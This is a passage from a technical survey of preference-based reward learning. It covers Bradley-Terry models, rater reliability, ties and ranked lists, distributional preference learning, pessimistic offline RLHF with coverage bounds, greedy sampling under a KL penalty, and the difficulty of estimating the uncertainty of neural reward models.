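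Discussions of confidence in preference learning often confuse three things. Preference strength is how far the probability of preferring one segment lies from one half. Rater reliability is how closely a person's answers follow the rewards that the method is meant to learn. The amount of evidence is how narrowly the labels together determine a reward. Each can vary while the others stay the same. A careful person may have only a slight preference, a careless person may misreport a strong one, and 500 labels can establish that a preference is slight.

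Segment B's 300 wins in 500 comparisons could come from very different groups of people:

- Everyone slightly prefers B and chooses it 60% of the time.
- Three fifths of people firmly prefer B, and two fifths firmly prefer the reference.
- Everyone firmly prefers B, but people answer at random four times out of five. B then wins all the attentive answers and half of the random ones, which makes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

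In all these cases the Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward of 0.405 with a standard error of 0.09. If each person judged the pair only once, no analysis of the 500 labels can distinguish the cases.

### Where preference strength comes from

Of the three, the Bradley-Terry reward represents only preference strength, through the reward gap. Even estimating that strength requires information beyond the single label, because one win, like C's, indicates the likely direction of a preference but very little about its size.

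We can learn the size by having people compare the same pair many times, as they did with B, or compare each segment with several others. The second way works because, in the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons.

Common practice makes the second way difficult. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) points out that programs usually draw each pair independently, so a segment isn't compared with multiple others. The reward model must then infer preference strength from comparisons of segments that merely look similar.

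### Reliability and the scale of the rewards

The standard Bradley-Terry model treats all annotators as equally reliable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the model's Gumbel-distributed errors to annotators' biases and assumes these biases have the same scale for everyone.

To let reliability vary, researchers multiply the reward gap by a rationality parameter $\beta$:

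$$P = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_1 - R_2)\big).$$

The parameter $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature described earlier. At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random, however much the two segments' rewards differ. As $\beta$ grows, the person chooses the higher-reward segment more consistently.

A reward gap of 1 at a rationality of 1 gives a preference probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. A gap of 0.5 at a rationality of 2 gives the same probability, because the product of gap and rationality is still 1. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) states that multiplying all the rewards by a number and dividing all the rationality parameters by it leaves the likelihood unchanged. Without a further assumption, no number of labels can separate the scale of the rewards from people's rationality. The ordinary fit sets the rationality parameter $\beta$ to 1 by convention,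 so the reward it estimates is actually the reward times the rationality.

This does little harm if everyone is equally reliable, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. It matters more when reliability varies. Suppose two segments both have a true reward of 1. A careful person with $\beta = 2$ compares one of them with the reference, and a hasty person with $\beta = 0.5$ compares the other. The segments win 88% and 62% of the time, so the ordinary fit gives them rewards of 2 and 0.5. More labels from the same two people would only shrink the standard errors around these misleading values.

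Two people's reliability can be compared if they judge the same pair of segments. If one segment wins at log-odds of 2 with the first person and 0.5 with the second, the first person's reliability $\beta$ is four times the second's. This gives only a ratio, so the common scale is still undetermined. Shejole and colleagues fix it by centring the rewards on 0 and rescaling them to a root-mean-square of 1. Their model also allows a negative $\beta$ for people who deliberately give wrong answers. Reversing the sign of every reward and every $\beta$ then changes no probability, so one has to assume something like an honest majority to settle the signs.

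### How much do models of rater reliability help?

The gains on ordinary data are small. Shejole and colleagues used 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers judged which of two photographed people was older. Their model ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly by true age, compared with 79.01% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The creators of the dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which left less for the model to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%.

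The benefit is larger when many raters are unreliable. The researchers added artificial workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or gave reversed answers, until 44% of the workers were artificial. Models with a reliability parameter still performed well, while the ordinary model's ranking became much worse. However, each reliability parameter is one more unknown to estimate, and the advantage of these models shrank in simulations with few comparisons.

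Crowd-BT, an older model that Shejole and colleagues also tested, instead assumes that a worker reports the opposite of a Bradley-Terry choice at a fixed rate, even when the better option is obvious. With a reward gap of 6, a worker who reverses 20% of choices picks the better item 80% of the time. A worker with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 95% of the time, because the $\beta$ model assumes that careless people rarely miss large differences. Crowd-BT did slightly better on the reading passages and slightly worse on the photographs, so neither assumption is clearly right.

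A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides a rater's competence into deliberateness, $\beta$, and knowledgeability, $\lambda$. Each rater has their own version of the reward parameters, equal to the true ones plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $1/\lambda$. A deliberate rater with a low $\lambda$ repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and a model without $\lambda$ would treat each repetition as further evidence.

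Labels from one such person can't reveal the mistake. The algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues uses the labels only as a starting point and then observes numerical rewards, which can correct the mistake. In simulations with 10 options and 20 stored labels, it learned faster when the rater was more deliberate or more knowledgeable. When it had to estimate $\beta$ from the labels, it still beat a method that ignored them, although less clearly than with the true value. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to comparisons of whole trajectories. A strictly offline method would need other raters or test questions with known answers to detect a mistaken view.

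Models that account for preference strength and rater reliability require a record of who gave each label. They reflect the amount of evidence only if they also keep a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this by combining a Bradley-Terry model with rater-quality parameters and uncertainty estimates.

### An "equally good" option

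Another approach is to ask people for more than a choice between two segments. The simplest addition is a third answer, "equally good". One can count it as half a win for each segment, as Christiano and colleagues did, or give ties a probability of their own. Newman uses a model that Davidson proposed in 1970. With a reward gap of $\Delta = R_1 - R_2$, it can be written as

$$P(\text{1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + 2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2} + 2\nu}.$$

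The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are and equals the odds of a tie between two segments with the same reward. Among comparisons that don't end in a tie, the odds of preferring segment 1 are $e^{\Delta}$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The two treatments of ties can give different rewards. Suppose a segment wins 4 comparisons with the reference, loses 2 and ties 4. Counting ties as half-wins gives it 6 wins out of 10 and a reward of $\log(6/4) = 0.405$. Davidson's model, fitted to this pair alone, gives it a reward of $\log(4/2) = 0.693$ and accounts for the ties with $\nu = 0.71$.

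Unlike a win, a tie gives some information about preference strength, because it suggests that the reward gap is small. But one tie is weak evidence. With $\nu = 0.5$, people call two equal segments a tie 33% of the time, and they still do so 18% of the time when the gap is 3. Ties also don't show how reliable the person is, since a hasty person can click "equally good" to save effort. Nor does the reward reflect the amount of evidence, since a segment with one tie gets the same reward as one with 500 ties, in this case 0.

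"Equally good" is also different from "I can't tell". The separate "can't compare" answer in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues came closest to recording how sure a person was, but the reward model was never trained on it. Some projects ask for grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", which record preference strength directly. Choi and colleagues note that finer grades are more expensive to collect. Such grades also bring back the scale problem, because two people may choose different grades for the same strength of preference.

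### Recovering preference strength from ranked lists

Choi and colleagues try to get information about preference strength from ordinary answers ("better", "worse" or "equally good") by choosing the comparisons more carefully. Their method, Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), builds a ranked list:

1. The list starts with one randomly chosen segment.
2. A person compares a new segment with one near the middle of the list. If the two are equally good, the new segment joins that group. Otherwise the search continues in the better or the worse half until the segment has a place.
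3. After 100 answers, a new list begins.
4. The program turns every pair of segments within a list into a preference label and trains the reward model on all of these labels.

In the experiments, each answer produced about 11 labels with LiRE, but the segments were less varied. LiRE added about one new segment for every two answers, while independent pairs add two per answer.

The method also replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with the segment's total reward, so the probability of preferring segment 1 becomes $R_1/(R_1+R_2)$, with all rewards positive. A segment's total reward is then the exponential of what the usual formula would assign, which widens the differences among the best segments. Choi and colleagues tested both changes on simulated robot-arm tasks, using 500 answers that a program generated from the true reward. The table shows how often the resulting policies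 succeeded.

| Comparisons | Formula | Press button | Close box | Turn dial | Pull lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | Usual | 9.6% | 10.3% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Ranked lists | Usual | 12.9% | 22.7% | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| Independent pairs | Modified | 36.9% | 11.3% | 77.3% | 70.2% |
| Ranked lists | Modified | 67.2% | 51.5% | 79.1% | 95.7% |

Ranked lists helped on all four tasks, but with the usual formula they added only 3 to 16 percentage points. Much of the full method's advantage depends on the modified formula. On the box task, the correlation between learned and true segment rewards rose from 0.76 to 0.85 with lists alone and to 0.96 with both changes. On a separate sweeping task, LiRE did slightly worse than the standard method with 500 answers and clearly worse with 1,000 (76% versus 91%).

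The only test with human answers was more favourable to the lists. One of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task, and lists raised the success rate from 38% to 78% under the usual formula. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one person who knew the purpose of the experiment.

A ranking still contains less information than the distances between rewards. If a person ranks three segments, the gap between the best and worst must be larger than the gap between either pair of neighbours, but the order doesn't show whether the middle segment is closer to the top or the bottom. If people call segments equal whenever their rewards differ by less than some threshold, the number of groups between two segments gives a rough idea of their distance. Consistent with this, LiRE did better when the simulated rater noticed smaller differences. With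 a coarse enough rater, LiRE's advantage on the button task nearly disappeared.

LiRE therefore captures part of preference strength, but it treats all answers as equally reliable. When the researchers reversed up to 30% of labels at random, its performance fell less than with independent pairs, though random reversals are easier to average out than one person's consistent mistakes. LiRE can also make the evidence look larger than it is, because it turns the 500 answers into about 5,700 labels. A standard error that counted these labels as independent would be less than a third of its correct size.

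The method also has to choose each comparison based on the previous answers, so it works for collecting a dataset but can't recover preference strength from independent pairs that someone has already labelled.

### Disagreement and hidden criteria

The people who label a dataset may also want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was told to apply, or even the day of the week.

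One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it has an average benefit of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the Bradley-Terry reward for doing so is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. A weak preference counts as much as a strong one because each label has the same weight.

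Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an option to the others. They also show that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a probability distribution over scores instead of one score. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context may affect the option's score. They tested the method on a chatbot dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. It detected the conflict between the two criteria without information on which criterion each label reflected. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer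 jailbroken responses, which are produced by prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels can't identify how preferences are distributed among annotators, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, if half of the raters rank three options as 1, 2, 3 and the other half as 3, 2, 1, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked the options at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because option 2 never comes first among the divided raters but comes first a third of the time in random rankings. A distribution learned from anonymous pairs therefore depends partly on the shape the method's designers assumed.

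Distributional preference learning captures how much preferences vary across people and criteria, which a single reward can't represent. It doesn't separate sincere disagreement from careless answers, since both can widen the distribution. The width also doesn't measure the amount of evidence. If people really are divided 60–40 over segment B, its distribution should stay wide even after five million comparisons. This matters for UA-PbRL because Xu and colleagues compare their method with distributional preference learning, among other methods.

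### Ratings with probabilities

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability of preferring one response to another is the probability that its rating is higher when one draws both ratings independently:

$$P = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_1(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_2(t).$$

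The distribution of a response's scores can have two peaks, for example at 2 and 8, if some people love the response and others hate it. The continuous version of this approach reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when all scores have Gumbel distributions of the same fixed shape.

Training with this formula instead of the Bradley-Terry loss improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points on standard tests of reward models. The researchers also added labels that call individual responses good, normal or bad. These labels reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often it was right from 10.6% to 5.2%. The researchers measured this gap on the three quality levels, so it shows that the model's confidence is reasonable when it judges the quality of chatbot responses. They didn't test the model on segments of robot behaviour or check whether rarely compared items get wider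 distributions.

The paper presents the variance of the ratings as a measure of the model's confidence, but the training objective gives little reason to treat it as a measure of how much evidence there is. Suppose each of our three segments has its own rating distribution and the reference has a fixed one. Under maximum likelihood, the same distribution then fits A and B equally well, because both won 60% of their comparisons. For C, the single label is most probable if the model puts all the probability on a rating of 9. The variance is then zero, so C looks the most certain of the three even though it has only one comparison.

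## When does missing confidence lead to a worse policy?

A reward without a measure of confidence leads to a worse policy when the RL algorithm can choose behaviour that people rarely compared. Maximising the reward favours behaviour whose reward is overestimated, and the largest overestimates usually belong to the segments with the fewest comparisons.

### Why maximising favours poorly known rewards

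A fitted reward is the true reward plus an error. When an algorithm picks the segment with the highest fitted reward from many, it tends to pick one whose error is positive. Negative errors do less harm, because the algorithm passes over an underestimated segment and takes the next best one.

Suppose a policy can choose B or any of 20 other segments. People prefer each of the 20 to the reference only 40% of the time, and each has five comparisons. Each has a 9% chance of winning at least four of the five, which would give it a reward of at least 1.39, well above B's 0.405. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 84%. The algorithm will therefore usually choose a segment that people like less than the reference, even though B's reward is based on 500 comparisons. This would almost never happen if every segment had 500 comparisons.

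In this example, each segment's share of wins is correct on average. The bias comes from selecting the highest estimate, so checking the estimates one at a time would not reveal it.

Among A, B and C, the maximum-likelihood choice is C, whose reward has no upper limit. An alternative is to compare lower confidence bounds. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the lowest chance of winning at which a record at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. C won its only comparison, so its lower bound is 5%.

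| Segment | Wins | Maximum-likelihood reward | Lower bound on the chance of winning | Lower bound on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0.405 | 19% | −1.5 |
| B | 300 of 500 | 0.405 | 56% | 0.25 |
| C | 1 of 1 | no finite value | 5% | −2.9 |

Choosing by lower bound gives B, the only segment whose bound is above the reference's reward of 0. Choosing a policy by a lower confidence bound on its value is called pessimism. Pessimism doesn't rule out all rarely compared behaviour. A segment with five wins in five comparisons has a lower bound of 0.20, just below B's, and a sixth straight win would raise it to 0.43.

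Pessimism can also lead to a worse policy. If people really preferred C to the reference 99% of the time, C's true reward would be 4.6, and the pessimistic policy would miss it. An online learner could try C and ask for more comparisons, so uncertainty can be a reason to explore. An offline learner has to choose a policy without being able to check.

### A reward that converges and a policy that fails

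More data does not necessarily solve the problem, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In their basic one-step setting, the agent observes a state, picks one action and receives a reward. The reward is linear, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ contains their unknown weights. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

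Let $x_n$ be the difference between the features of the two actions in comparison $n$, and let $\theta^\star$ be the true weights. Zhu and colleagues measure the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ by

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x_n^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^\star)\big)^2, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n x_n^\top .$$

This is the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. Leaving out a small term that keeps $\Sigma$ invertible, their bound is

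$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. The number $\gamma$ is a lower limit on $p(1-p)$, the same factor that appears in the Fisher information. It is small if some comparisons could be nearly foregone conclusions. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so by this measure the estimate converges.

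But the average error weights each pair by its share of the data. If only one of the $N$ comparisons involves a particular pair, the fit can be badly wrong about that pair while the average error still falls to zero as $N$ grows. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example of this with one state and four actions. $N-1$ of the comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, and one is between actions 2 and 3. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

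| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if action 2 beats action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Action 2 is worse than action 3 by 1, so it wins their only comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fit has the same problem as with segment C: a larger first weight always makes that one label more probable. The fitted values in the table, which assume a large $N$, are finite only because Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights. A policy that maximises the fitted reward then picks action 1 and loses 1 compared with action 4, the best choice. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 however many comparisons people make. (The theorem claims this for every $N$ above 1, but the printed proof is for $N$ above 500.)

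The fitted gap between actions 2 and 3 is wrong by about 2.4, but with 10,000 comparisons this adds only 0.024 to the root-mean-square error over the dataset. The reward model's predictions would therefore look excellent in a test on new pairs drawn in the same way. Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times, and found that the reward estimate converged while the policy failed to improve.

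The construction is extreme because the critical pair gets only one comparison, however large the dataset is. If comparisons of that pair always made up 1% of the data, the estimate of its reward gap would eventually become accurate and the failure would disappear. The example is closest to datasets in which new recordings keep adding new behaviour, so some segments always have only one or two comparisons.

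Zhu and colleagues connect their result to a 2022 observation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward. Selecting actions with overestimated rewards would produce this pattern, but so could a reward model that is wrong for other reasons.

### A penalty for poor coverage

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, pessimistic maximum likelihood, keeps the fitted weights but changes how the algorithm scores a policy. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the actions that policy $\pi$ picks, and let $v$ be the features of some reference behaviour. The score is

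$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar\phi_\pi - v)},$$

where $f$ is the error bound given above. The first term is the policy's estimated reward relative to the reference, and the second is a penalty for features that the comparisons cover poorly. The reference is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

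In the four-action example, with action 3 as the reference, the square root in the penalty is about $\sqrt{N}$ for actions 1 and 2 and about 1 for action 4. Since $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, the penalty on actions 1 and 2 stays roughly constant, while the penalty on action 4 falls towards zero. Until action 4's penalty is small enough, the pessimistic policy picks action 3, which loses only 0.1.

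The data cover action 4 even though nobody compared it with anything, because its reward comes from the feature that distinguishes action 1 from action 2, and people compared those two $N-1$ times. Coverage in this sense depends on what the comparisons reveal about a behaviour's reward, whether or not the behaviour appears in them.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy's loss compared with the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ is at most

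$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{(\bar\phi_{\pi^\star} - v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\bar\phi_{\pi^\star} - v)} .$$

The last factor is the coverage condition. If it stays bounded as the dataset grows, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The condition concerns only the optimal policy, so the data may cover all the others badly. The same guarantee holds relative to any other policy if that policy's features replace the optimal policy's in the formula.

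When the error bound holds, each policy's score is at most its true value relative to the reference. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at least its own score, which is at least the optimal policy's score. The optimal policy's score is below its true value by at most twice its penalty, so the chosen policy is worse than the optimal one by at most that amount. Poorly covered policies don't weaken this guarantee, because their scores are low.

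Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case over problems with a given level of coverage, no method can make the loss shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. They extend the guarantee to comparisons of whole trajectories when the algorithm knows how the environment responds to actions. But for nonlinear rewards, their error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data, and they note that the penalty may not be directly applicable to a neural network.

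### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the restriction to linear rewards. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, gets its measure of confidence directly from the likelihood:

1. It finds the maximum-likelihood reward within a chosen class of reward functions, such as neural networks of a certain size.
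2. It collects every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance $\zeta$ of the maximum. This is the confidence set, $\mathcal{R}$.
3. It scores each policy by its expected return under the least favourable reward function in the set, relative to a reference distribution of trajectories $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and returns the policy with the highest score:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(\tau)\big)\Big).$$

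The set keeps information about the shape of the likelihood curve that the ordinary pipeline discards. With $\zeta = 2$, it includes all rewards under which the observed labels are at least 14% as probable as under the best fit. The lowest such reward is −1.4 for A, 0.22 for B and −1.9 for C. B's curve is steep, so its lowest reward is close to its estimate, while C's single label is compatible with a reward far below 0. FREEHAND would therefore choose B, which also had the highest lower confidence bound.

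The guarantee again depends on coverage. For a target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, which can be the optimal one, take the true reward gap between two trajectories and subtract the gap under a candidate reward function $r$. Let $b_r$ be the mean of this error when the first trajectory comes from the target policy and the second from the reference, and let $s_r$ be its root mean square over pairs like those in the dataset. The coverage coefficient is

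$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max\Big(0,\; \sup_{r}\, \frac{b_r}{s_r}\Big).$$

The coefficient is large if some reward function can be nearly right about the compared pairs and still badly underestimate the target policy, and infinite if such a function can be exactly right about them.

Zhan and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss relative to the target policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\;C_{\text{cov}}^2\;\kappa^2\,\log(M/\delta)}{N}},$$

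where $c$ is a constant and $M$ measures how many distinct reward functions the class contains. The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little one learns from one-sided comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model it is about 5 if the total rewards of trajectories span a range of 1, and about 150 if they span a range of 5. The number of comparisons needed grows with its square. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true reward function and that the labels follow the assumed preference model. A confidence set can't protect against a reward that none of its members resembles.

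If the target policy is the reference itself, the coverage coefficient is 0, so with high probability the learned policy does at least as well as the reference behaviour, however small the dataset is. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one side of the recorded comparisons as the reference. The learned policy is then unlikely to be worse than that recorded behaviour, and can improve on it as far as the labels allow.

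When the algorithm must also learn how the environment responds to actions, it builds a second confidence set for the environment and chooses the policy that does best under the worst combination of reward and environment from the two sets. Optimizing a policy against the worst member of a set is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty term, and practical methods often use a few separately trained reward models instead of a full confidence set.

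### Why conservatism about actions is not enough

For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximating their penalty with existing offline RL algorithms, such as Conservative Q-Learning. But these algorithms discourage only actions that are rare in the recordings, and they treat the fitted rewards as correct.

Suppose the dataset contains 2,000 recordings each of A, B and C, with the same few labels for A and C as before. An ordinary offline RL algorithm wouldn't penalise C, since C is as common as B. Another 2,000 recordings of C would improve the algorithm's estimate of what happens after C's actions, but only more comparisons could provide evidence about whether people like C.

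Zhu and colleagues describe the work of Shin and colleagues as an approximation of pessimistic maximum likelihood, because the policy comes from a conservative offline RL algorithm. Shin and colleagues do estimate the reward's uncertainty, but they use the estimate to decide which pairs a person should compare next.

Ordinary conservatism can still help indirectly. According to Xu and colleagues, some segments get few comparisons because they occur rarely in the recordings. If so, a policy that stays close to common behaviour will also avoid many of them. This works only if people compared a representative sample of the recordings and rare segments consist of rare actions.

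The second condition often fails, since an unusual sequence can consist entirely of common steps. Suppose an agent picks x or y at each of two steps and earns a reward for each choice. The recordings contain only "x then y" and "y then x", in equal numbers. Each action is common at each step, so an ordinary conservative algorithm would not penalise "x then x". Suppose also that people find the two recorded sequences equally good. Then x could be better than y by the same amount at both steps, or worse by the same amount at both. No number of comparisons between the recorded sequences can settle which is true, although the answer determines whether "x then x" is the best policy or the worst. Standard offline RL avoids this difficulty because its dataset contains a reward for each step.

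Zhan and colleagues prove a general result of this kind about per-step coverage, the ratio of how often the optimal policy takes each action in each state to how often the data contain it. Even when this ratio never exceeds a fixed number $C$ above 1, there are problems in which every method's expected loss stays above a positive constant, however many comparisons it has. In the worst case, their positive result needs coverage of whole trajectories, which can be much more demanding. If the optimal policy is twice as likely as the data to take the right action at each of ten steps, it can be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely to produce the right trajectory.

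### When the point estimate is good enough

Pessimism changes the choice only when policies differ in how well the data cover them. If A, B and C each had 500 comparisons and won about 60% of them, their lower bounds would all be about 0.15 below their estimates, and the ranking would stay the same except in near-ties. Confidence also matters less when the gap in reward is large. A segment that wins 90 of 100 comparisons has a reward of 2.2 and a lower bound of about 1.6, so it ranks above B by either measure, even though B has five times as many comparisons.

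Zhan and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which people compare single actions in the same state and judge them by how well things would go afterwards under the best policy. Their algorithm fits each action's advantage by maximum likelihood and picks the action with the highest, without using a confidence set. Its guarantee requires data covering the states that the optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there. This coverage is sufficient if the comparisons also include every alternative action in those states, because no poorly known action is then left to overestimate. They also assume that near-ties between the best action and the others are not too common.

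The most direct challenge to pessimism comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They study the objective that developers of language models commonly use, which rewards a policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the model as it was before RL:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big(R(x,a)\big) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big).$$

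Here $x$ is a prompt, $a$ is a response, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi(a|x) \propto \pi_0(a|x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)} .$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy can make a response at most $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, which limits how much probability an overestimated reward can add. Suppose the reference policy picks A, B, C and the reference segment equally often, and the fit gives C the highest allowed reward, 1. With $\eta = 1$, the new policy picks C 40% of the time. With $\eta = 10$, it picks C 99.5% of the time, almost as if there were no penalty.

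Wu and colleagues prove that, under this objective, one can simply use the policy that is optimal for the maximum-likelihood reward, with no confidence bound. They call this greedy sampling. The result covers the offline case with the Bradley-Terry model, under these assumptions:

- The problem has a single step, as when a language model answers one prompt.
- The true reward lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a finite set of $M$ candidate reward functions. (They say that standard arguments extend their results to infinite sets.)
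- The data cover the reference policy. The coverage coefficient $C_0$ is the highest ratio, over all prompts and pairs of responses, between the probability that the reference policy produces the pair and the probability of the pair in the data, if one draws its two responses separately.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is then at most $\epsilon$ if the number of comparisons satisfies

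$$N \ge 6\,\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\, C_0\,\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{\epsilon} .$$

The required number grows like $1/\epsilon$, whereas the bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues imply growth like $1/\epsilon^2$. A pessimistic method had already achieved the faster rate under the KL penalty, so the new finding is that greedy sampling achieves it too, with less computation. The drawback is that the factor $6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}$ grows exponentially with $\eta$, from about 120 at $\eta = 1$ to 1.8 million at $\eta = 5$.

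This is consistent with the four-action example, where the data contain no comparison with action 4. If the reference policy sometimes picks action 4, the coverage coefficient is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. If it never does, no policy with a finite KL penalty can pick it either. Wu and colleagues also measure loss differently from the example, by comparing the learned policy with the best one under the penalised objective, which may earn much less reward than the best policy overall.

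Uneven comparisons are a problem for this theorem too. In the running example, C appears in one of 506 comparisons. If the order within each pair is random, C has a 1 in 1,012 chance of filling any given place in a pair. A reference policy that picks C a quarter of the time is 253 times as likely to produce it, so the coverage coefficient for two draws of C is $253^2$, or about 64,000. Greedy sampling is safe when the comparisons cover the reference policy's usual behaviour well and $\eta$ is small. The theorem guarantees little about behaviour that the reference policy often produces but people rarely compared, and it doesn't cover robots that act over many steps.

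Wu and colleagues' experiments also leave the offline question open, because they simulated online learning, with six actions and $\eta = 1$. They compared greedy sampling with methods that favour uncertain actions to explore. Greedy sampling learned at a similar rate, with a slightly higher cumulative loss.

### Benchmarks that hide the problem

A useless reward did as well as the true one on the hopping-robot task, and Shin and colleagues found the same on many standard offline RL tasks. If methods with and without confidence estimates score equally on such a task, this is only weak evidence that confidence is unimportant.

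Shin and colleagues find that the reward matters when the recordings are highly varied or cover several different tasks. Imitating the average of such data isn't enough, so the algorithm needs the reward to choose among behaviours. This variety also tends to leave few comparisons for each behaviour, so overconfident rewards should do the most harm on these tasks.

Overconfidence may still do harm on a task where a constant reward does well. A constant reward doesn't favour any recorded behaviour over another, so a conservative algorithm stays close to the data as a whole. A reward with one large overestimate, like C's, pulls the policy towards the overestimated behaviour. To test for that harm, an experimenter would have to include bad behaviour that is recorded but rarely compared, and that looks good in the few labels it has.

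## How can the uncertainty of a neural reward model be estimated?

The standard errors for segments A, B and C come directly from the curvature of the likelihood. A neural reward model has no separate reward for each segment, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty in other ways, most commonly by training several networks on the labels and measuring how much their rewards differ.

### Why the classical standard errors don't carry over

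Recorded segments rarely repeat, so a neural reward model has no simple count of comparisons for each one. The model learns about each segment mainly from similar ones, and the network's features determine which segments are similar.

The network also has far more parameters than there are labels. The reward networks of Shin and colleagues have five hidden layers, with 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 units. In the maze tasks, where a state consists of four numbers, this makes about 177,000 parameters, which they fitted to 15 comparisons in the small maze. The Fisher information matrix would have about 31 billion entries. Each comparison adds information in only one direction of parameter space, so the matrix is zero in all but 15 directions at most and can't be inverted to get standard errors. Some of the undetermined directions are harmless (for example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters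 but no reward), but others change the rewards of segments that nobody compared.

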